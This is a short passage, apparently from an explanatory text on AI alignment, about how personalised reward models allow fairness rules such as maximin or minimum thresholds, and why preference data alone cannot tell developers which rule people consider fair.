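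Personal rewards allow rules that a pooled reward model can't support, such as maximising the lowest reward in any group, or requiring a minimum for everyone before raising the average. Developers can calculate the outcome under several rules and see who loses under each. They still have to choose one, and they can't learn from preference data about A, B and C which rule people would consider fair.
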